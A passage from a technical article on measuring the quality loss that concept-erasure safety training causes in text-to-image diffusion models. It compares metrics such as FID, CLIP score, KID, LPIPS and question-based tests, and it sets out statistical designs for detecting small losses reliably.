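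Saha and colleagues also found that adjectives moved to the wrong object. After erasing "bench", they asked for two things, such as a wooden bench and a bird, and sometimes the bench disappeared and the bird became wooden. The second object wrongly took on the first one's adjective in 35.0% of the base model's pictures and 60.0% of AdvUnlearn's. A wooden bird may look realistic, so a score that doesn't take the prompt into account is unlikely to detect the mistake.

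### Things that often appear with the erased concept

Kim and colleagues ran their labelling test not only on "stars" for Van Gogh but also on "person" for nudity and "freshwater" for tench. Each is an ordinary thing that tends to appear in pictures of the erased concept. They call the share of pictures for which CLIP picks the right word the CARE score. These are the scores of the three robustness-trained methods, with the changes in FID and CLIP score on 30,000 COCO captions:

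| Erased concept | Tested word | Method | FID change | CLIP change | CARE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | person (base: 97%) | AdvUnlearn | +1.41 | −2.1 | 36% |
| Nudity | person | STEREO | +3.71 | −2.3 | 11% |
| Nudity | person | ReCARE | −0.27 | −0.8 | 94% |
| Van Gogh | stars (base: 89%) | AdvUnlearn | −0.08 | −0.3 | 76% |
| Van Gogh | stars | STEREO | +4.05 | −0.9 | 31% |
| Van Gogh | stars | ReCARE | +2.12 | −0.4 | 90% |
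| Tench | freshwater (base: 95%) | AdvUnlearn | +0.14 | −0.4 | 66% |
| Tench | freshwater | STEREO | +1.75 | −1.6 | 62% |
| Tench | freshwater | ReCARE | +0.20 | −0.6 | 97% |

The tench results are the clearest example of hidden damage. AdvUnlearn's FID rose by 0.14, slightly less than ReCARE's, but CLIP recognized freshwater in only 66% of AdvUnlearn's pictures, compared with 97% of ReCARE's. The Van Gogh results show the opposite problem, with ReCARE's FID 2.20 points worse than AdvUnlearn's even though ReCARE kept stars better.

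The results for "person" are less certain. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP, another model that relates images to text, and claim that the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but AdvUnlearn went from one of the lowest scores with CLIP to the highest with SigLIP, at 80% compared with 47% for the base model. Some CARE scores also differ between the paper's tables. UCE, for example, has 83% in one and 91% in another.

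Other evidence favors the CLIP version. People also checked the pictures for all three concepts, and their counts correlated strongly with the CLIP scores (0.905). The paper shows AdvUnlearn failing to draw a person from the prompt "A person". STEREO scored well below the base model with both CLIP and SigLIP, so the evidence that it lost quality seems stronger. But ReCARE's lead over both methods deserves some caution, because ReCARE's designers also created the score and its training specifically protects words of this kind.

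### When CLIP score helps

CLIP score detects damage that FID misses when the damage affects many captions and the pictures still look plausible. If a model draws an empty street for "a man walking down a street", FID may hardly change, but CLIP score should fall. COCO captions often mention people, so missing people might explain part of the 2.1-point drop in CLIP score after AdvUnlearn erases nudity.

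Preference models such as ImageReward also take the prompt into account. In Moon and colleagues' test, FID on COCO improved from 13.203 to 12.975 after MACE erased celebrities, but ImageReward on the same 30,000 captions fell from 0.172 to 0.010. The captions could therefore be used to detect a loss that FID alone did not reflect. The share of related words that the model could draw also halved, from 48.2% to 24.1%.

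Both FID and CLIP score can fail to show damage when the damaged subject is rare, as with AdvUnlearn and freshwater. CLIP score can also fail to show damage when it is measured only on pictures of the damaged subject. Kim and colleagues retrained STEREO with different lists of words to protect, then asked each version for "A person". Two versions had almost identical CLIP scores, 0.1918 and 0.1917, but a separate detector found a person in 71% of the pictures from one and 92% from the other.

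This is partly because the average CLIP similarity between a picture and its prompt is hard to interpret. The CARE score also uses CLIP, but to classify the picture under one of a set of labels, so each answer is either right or wrong. This works only if the researcher has already guessed which words to test.

### Asking questions about the picture

TIFA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the prompt into questions that a second model answers about the picture. For "a brown dog beside a red bicycle", the questions might be whether there is a dog, whether it is brown, whether there is a bicycle, and whether it is red. If the colors are swapped, two of the four answers should be no, and the researcher can see which details are wrong. CLIP score would give a single number, perhaps only slightly lower than for a correct picture.

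Moon and colleagues adapted this idea to test whether a model with a concept erased still draws the other things in a prompt that mentions that concept. A language model listed the other physical things in each of 1,000 prompts per concept and wrote a question about each thing. The base model's pictures contained 56.4% of these things, compared with 60.1% for AC, 54.8% for ESD and 49.7% for Receler. Several methods scored higher than the base model, probably because the base model also had to fit the erased concept into the picture.

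ESD lost less than two percentage points on this test but more than half of its ability to draw related words, so a test based on questions still needs the right prompts. Moon and colleagues left unsafe content out of the test because such concepts tend to affect the whole prompt, so its results don't cover nudity.

Questions don't measure realism very well either. A yes-or-no test would accept a bicycle with bent wheels because it is still a bicycle. Similarly, Kim and colleagues noticed that human checkers counted people as present in STEREO's pictures even though the figures were badly degraded. The answers can also be wrong because the model that gives them makes mistakes.

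### The case for keeping FID

FID is still useful for finding models that have collapsed. In Moon and colleagues' test on unsafe content, it rose sharply for two seriously damaged models, SA and MACE. SA's FID was 53.384, compared with 13.203 for the base model, and SA could draw only 9.7% of related words. MACE's FID was 22.153, its ImageReward score dropped to −1.403, and it could draw only 13.3% of related words.

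Kynkäänniemi and colleagues show that FID is easy to manipulate, but they still say that large values quite reliably indicate failed training. They also consider FID dependable for tracking a single model through training, and they find that when small changes to settings improve FID, the images generally improve too. The main problems arise when researchers compare very different architectures or training methods.

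A comparison between a base model and its safety-trained copy falls between those cases. The two usually share an architecture, which helps the comparison, but erasure deliberately changes what the model draws. This can shift the mix of objects in its images and so change FID without affecting quality.

FID also takes little compute once the images exist. Many papers report no other measure of realism, so dropping FID would make new results harder to relate to theirs. Most published scores can't be compared directly, but a researcher who reruns an older method in the same test can at least check whether its FID changes by about as much as the original paper reported.

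Researchers can keep FID and add a better measure by running the same images through DINOv2 or CLIP. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming any improvement in FID with features from a network not trained on ImageNet. To measure damage to related concepts, though, researchers have to generate new images from prompts about those concepts.

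## How can a small quality loss be measured reliably?

Most published tests give one score per model, so readers can't tell whether a difference of a few tenths of a point came from safety training or from chance. A better test needs some planning and usually more images, but most of the statistics are simple.

### The noise floor

Researchers first score the base model several times, with the same prompts and settings but different random seeds. The spread of those scores is the noise floor. If the safety-trained model's score differs from the base model's by no more than chance would explain, the test hasn't detected a loss.

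Suppose five runs of the base model give FIDs of 16.6, 16.7, 16.7, 16.8 and 16.9. Their average is 16.74 and their standard deviation is 0.11. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the usual 5% test requires a new score to be at least about three standard deviations from the average. The team could therefore claim a loss only if a safety-trained model's FID were above about 17.1.

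Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how much their scores vary by chance, but Chong and Forsyth's measurements on other generators allow a rough guess. Random variation typically shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so Chong and Forsyth's standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06 with 50,000 images would become about 0.09 to 0.13 with the 10,000 that Zhang and colleagues used. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation only if two single scores differed by more than roughly 0.25 to 0.4. AdvUnlearn's rise of 0.26 for Van Gogh is at the bottom of that range, while its rise of 2.64 for nudity is far above it.

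Each combination of measure and sample size needs its own noise floor. This floor reflects only random variation, so a difference above it could still come from finite-sample bias or a harmless shift toward COCO's photographs.

### Giving both models the same prompts and noise

In a paired comparison, both models receive the same prompts and the same starting noise. Some captions are harder than others, and some starting noise leads to a poor picture whichever model uses it. Subtracting one model's score from the other's for each pair removes much of that shared variation. For a score that each image gets separately, such as CLIP score, the variance of the average difference is:

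(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂) / n

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores, r is the correlation between paired scores, and n is the number of pairs. Suppose both standard deviations are 3 points and n is 1,000. Without pairing, r is 0 and the average difference has a standard error of 0.13 points. If pairing gives a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.06 points. An unpaired test would need five times as many images to be equally precise.

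Pairing helps less when safety training changes the layout of most pictures, because the two models no longer produce similar images from the same noise. Its benefit for FID is also harder to predict, because FID doesn't score images individually.

Some samplers add new noise at every step, so a paired test has to keep that noise the same as well. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) used such a sampler to test its erasure method, which makes a picture less likely the more strongly CLIP associates it with the erased concept.

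They generated about 10,000 images per model, eight for each of about 1,200 prompts. Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so these provide less information than 10,000 images from different prompts would. With several images per prompt, a researcher should first average the difference between models for each prompt, then treat the prompts as the sample.

### Using the base model's images as the reference

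Pairing also lets evaluators measure how much each picture changed. The usual measure is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which runs both pictures through a neural network, compares their features at each position in several layers, and combines the squared differences using weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. Identical pictures score 0. Because LPIPS compares features at matching positions, moving a dog from left to right can raise the score considerably. A distance between whole-image features, such as those from DINOv2, is less sensitive to changes in layout.

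If FID compares a safety-trained model's images with base-model images made from the same starting noise, even a trivial change to the model gives a score above 0. To check whether a distance is larger than chance, researchers can measure the FID between two sets of base-model images made with different seeds. The safety-trained images should also use different seeds from the base images they are compared with.

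All of these measures detect change, which may be harmless. In *AdvAnchor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased nine artists' styles one at a time and compared pictures in the remaining styles with the base model's. All-but-One's pictures differed more from the base model's than AC's did, with an average LPIPS of 0.183 compared with 0.128. Yet a classifier recognized the correct style slightly more often in All-but-One's pictures (94.8%) than in AC's (94.2%).

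George and colleagues' results for artistic styles show a larger disagreement. They measured FID against the original Stable Diffusion's images for the same prompts, and used a vision-language model to check whether each picture showed what it should:

| Method | FID from base images | Erased style absent | Related styles kept | General prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 6.8 | 32% | 85% | 88% |
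| AC | 7.3 | 86% | 72% | 87% |
| TILDE | 9.6 | 88% | 76% | 84% |
| ESD | 10.0 | 55% | 81% | 84% |
| UCE | 14.8 | 29% | 93% | 87% |

UCE's images differed most from the base model's, but UCE kept more of the related styles than any other method here. Its changes may have been harmless, or they may have been flaws that a yes-or-no question doesn't detect. Someone would have to look at the images to find out.

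The base model is also an imperfect standard, because it can still draw the erased concept. George and colleagues therefore report a measure called FADE, which compares the erased model with one that never saw the concept during fine-tuning. For each model's images, FADE averages the log of that model's probability of producing the image divided by the other model's probability, then adds the two averages. It is 0 only if the models have identical distributions.

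FADE is a poor substitute for examining the generated images. It requires training a separate reference model for every concept, and its scores can be misleading. ScissorHands scored slightly better than AC (150 versus 152, where lower is better), even though ScissorHands drew only 30% of general prompts correctly and had an FID of 171.3.

### Kernel Inception Distance

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies CMMD's formula to FID's 2,048 Inception features, with a different measure of similarity. For two images with features a and b, the similarity is:

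k(a, b) = (a · b / 2048 + 1)³

KID adds the average similarities within the two sets of images and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Bińkowski and colleagues, who introduced KID, make the estimate unbiased by leaving comparisons of an image with itself out of the averages within each set. A simpler similarity shows why this works. Suppose each image has one feature, with a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the similarity of two images is the product of their features. The product for two independent images averages 0, which is correct, but the product of an image with itself averages 1. Including those self-comparisons for 100 images would raise the overall average to 0.01.

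KID still varies at small sample sizes. In the same example, suppose the two models' means differ by 0.1, so the true squared distance is 0.01. With 100 images from each model, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so many tests would give a negative estimate. With 10,000 images from each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.003, which is small enough to detect the difference.

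In *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) report both measures against the base model's own images. They erased five objects in succession from Stable Diffusion v2 and repeated the experiment with four different sets of objects. For each set, they removed COCO captions that named the erased objects, which left 4,838 to 4,992 clean prompts, and generated two images per prompt.

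After the first erasure with the DUGE method, KID was 0.000002 to 0.000084 across the four sets, and FID was 2.10 to 2.75. After the fifth, KID had risen to 0.00017 to 0.00057, and FID to 3.20 to 3.82. Much of the initial FID may be finite-sample bias, since KID was so close to zero. The later rise in both measures is better evidence that the images gradually moved away from the base model's.

Thakral and colleagues don't compare the base model with itself under new seeds. That comparison would show whether the smallest KIDs differ from chance. It would matter less for their much cruder baseline, which retrained the model to draw a random other object in place of the erased one, because that baseline's FID was already between 7.01 and 18.05 after one erasure.

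### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives a range of losses consistent with the data. For paired scores, the 95% interval is roughly the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the average drop is 0.20 CLIP points and the standard error is 0.06, the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.32.

FID has no such simple formula, so researchers might use the bootstrap. This method draws n images at random from the n available, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. Doing this perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the score varies. The bootstrap works well for averages, but the repeats cause a problem for FID. A resample of 10,000 images contains only about 6,300 different ones, and resampling adds to the finite-sample bias FID already has.

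Suppose a model has a true FID of 16.4 and a bias of 3.6, close to what Chen and colleagues found for ImageNet generators with 10,000 images. Its measured FID is about 20, but its resampled scores cluster around 23.6, with a spread of only a few tenths. The resulting interval would exclude both the true and the measured FID. Resampling also distorts KID, because two copies of the same image count as a pair of different images. Subtracting the base model's resampled FID cancels much of the extra bias, but not all of it if one model's images are more varied than the other's.

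A swap test can check whether a difference in FID between two models is probably due to chance, without generating new images. In each round, the researcher tosses a virtual coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' images, then computes the difference in FID between the resulting sets. Every image is used exactly once per round. If training had no effect, the swaps shouldn't matter, so 1,000 rounds show how large a difference chance can produce. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, ignoring sign, it is probably not due to chance. The test doesn't show how large the loss is. The safest way to estimate that is to generate several new sets of images and see how much the difference in FID varies.

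### Seeds and training runs

Generating images with new seeds shows how much one trained model's scores vary. Retraining with the same method and settings can produce a different model, because training also involves random choices. Zhao and colleagues found "notable performance variation" between fine-tuning runs with identical settings, so in their study of which replacement concepts work best, they averaged the results of three runs for each erased concept.

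Generating more images from one trained model doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs. Suppose FID has a standard deviation of 0.5 between training runs and 0.1 between image seeds. Scoring one trained model with ten image seeds still leaves an uncertainty of about 0.5 in the method's average FID. Training three models and scoring each once lowers it to about 0.3, with less than a third as many images.

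Three runs still give a wide 95% confidence interval, because they estimate the variation between runs poorly. The interval is the average plus or minus about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for five runs. Repeated training matters for claims about a method, such as the claim that AdvUnlearn hardly affects ordinary images, but it isn't needed to evaluate one released model.

### Asking people which picture is better

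The most direct test of quality is to show people two pictures for the same prompt, one from each model, and ask which is better. The researcher should hide which model made each picture and randomize which appears on the left. Asking separately about realism and agreement with the prompt also shows which kind of quality the model has lost.

If the models are equally good, people should choose the base model's picture about 50% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a true preference of p, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% significance level, is:

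n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For a 55% preference, this is (0.980 + 0.419)² / 0.0025, or about 783. Smaller preferences require many more comparisons:

| True preference for the base model | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

The comparisons have to be independent. If five people judge the same pair, their answers will tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, detecting a 55% preference would take about 1,720 judgments on 345 pairs. Showing each person different pairs would be more efficient.

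A study with human participants doesn't necessarily test quality on ordinary prompts. Thakral and colleagues asked 15 people whether the erased object was present in 25 images. That tests erasure, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a loss of quality in pictures of other things.

Learned preference models such as ImageReward make much larger tests practical. They also score each image separately, so they benefit fully from pairing. But their scores may miss flaws that people notice, or reward a polished style that has little to do with the quality loss. Researchers can check this by having people judge a few hundred of the same pairs. If the two often disagree, the human judgments should count for more.

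### Showing that a loss is small

A finding of "no significant difference" between two models does not show that safety training did no harm, because a small test often fails to detect a real loss. With 100 comparisons, a test would miss a true 55% preference for the base model about five times out of six.

To show that a loss is small, researchers have to decide beforehand how much loss they would tolerate. They then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, or an equivalence test if it also limits changes for the better. Suppose a team tolerates a drop of up to 0.3 points in CLIP score:

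| Measured drop | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | No loss detected, and any loss is within the tolerance |
| 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 | The loss is real but within the tolerance |
| 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 | The loss is real and may exceed the tolerance |
| 0.15 | −0.25 to 0.55 | Inconclusive |
| 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.62 | The loss exceeds the tolerance |

In a conventional significance test, neither the 0.05 drop nor the 0.15 drop would be significant, even though only the 0.05 result rules out a serious loss. Both drops of 0.20 would count as failures, although one of them is small enough to accept.

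The tolerance should reflect what users would notice or care about. A team could slightly degrade the base model in several ways, ask people to compare the pictures with the originals, and find the drop in CLIP score at which people begin to prefer the originals. Setting the tolerance still takes some judgment, but setting it before the test prevents researchers from choosing one because their method meets it.

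### A test with 1,000 images per model

A team that can afford 1,000 images from each model should rely on paired scores and human comparisons. It could proceed as follows:

1. Set the tolerances. For example, the team might accept a drop of up to 0.3 points in CLIP score and a preference for the base model of up to 55%.
2. Choose 800 COCO captions at random, and write 200 prompts about things related to the erased concept. Leave out any prompts that appear in the retain set.
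3. Generate one picture per prompt from each model, with the same noise, sampler, guidance scale and number of steps.
4. Compute CLIP score and ImageReward for every picture, and calculate a 95% interval for the average difference over the 800 captions.
5. Show each of the 800 caption pairs to one person, dividing the pairs among many people.
6. Sort the pairs by LPIPS and look at the ones that changed most.

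If paired CLIP scores vary as in the earlier example, the average drop has a margin of error of about 0.13 points. The margin for the human comparison is about 3.5 percentage points, so if people choose the base model's picture no more than 51.5% of the time, the result rules out a 55% preference for it. If the two models are equal, the chance of ruling out that preference is about 80%. The 200 related prompts can reveal only large losses, perhaps ten percentage points or more in the share of pictures that show the right thing.

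FID computed on a small set of images is useful only for finding serious damage. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a fast editing method, used the first 1,000 COCO captions to compare images from five methods with the base model's. When the methods erased Van Gogh, their FIDs ranged from 18.36 to 23.54, and their CLIP scores differed by at most 0.09 points. Without a noise floor, these results are too close to support a ranking. But when UCE erased ten celebrities, its FID reached 83.81 and its CLIP score fell from 26.53 to 24.07, which is clear evidence of damage.

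With this budget, the team can tell whether one trained model stays within the tolerances it set for prompt match and human preference on everyday captions. It can't tell much about variety, because each person sees only one picture per model and wouldn't notice if every kitchen looked the same. It also can't tell whether training the model again would give a similar result.

### A test with 30,000 images per model

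A team can test the training method itself with 30,000 images from the base model and 30,000 from safety-trained models. It trains three models the same way, changing only the random seed. The base model then generates three sets of 10,000 images, A, B and C, using the same prompts but different noise. The prompts are 9,000 COCO captions and 1,000 prompts about related things. Each trained model generates 10,000 images from the same prompts, with model 1 using the noise from set A, model 2 from B, and model 3 from C.

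The same images serve several purposes:

| Comparison | Use |
|---|---|
| Model 1 with A, model 2 with B, model 3 with C | Paired CLIP scores, preference scores and LPIPS |
| A with B, B with C, A with C | Noise floor for KID |
| Model 1 with B, model 2 with C, model 3 with A | KID from the base model, with different noise |
| Every set with COCO's photographs | Change in FID, corrected by extrapolation |

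For each trained model, the interval for the drop in CLIP score now extends only about 0.04 points on either side, which is precise enough to detect the 0.16-point drop in the earlier example of damaged lakes. The team could also test all three models against the 55% tolerance by showing people 800 pairs from each.

Suppose FID rises by 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 points in the three models. The average rise is 1.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.9. The team can conclude that the method raises FID and that the average rise is below a tolerance of 2 points. If its tolerance were 1 point, the result would be inconclusive, and the team should train more models before generating more images per model. With five models and the same spread, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.6, which still includes 1.

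A team evaluating one released model can instead generate all 30,000 images with that model, each from a different caption. This reduces the noise and finite-sample bias in FID and covers more subjects, but the result would apply only to that model. Even the test with three training runs covers only one erased concept and one base model.
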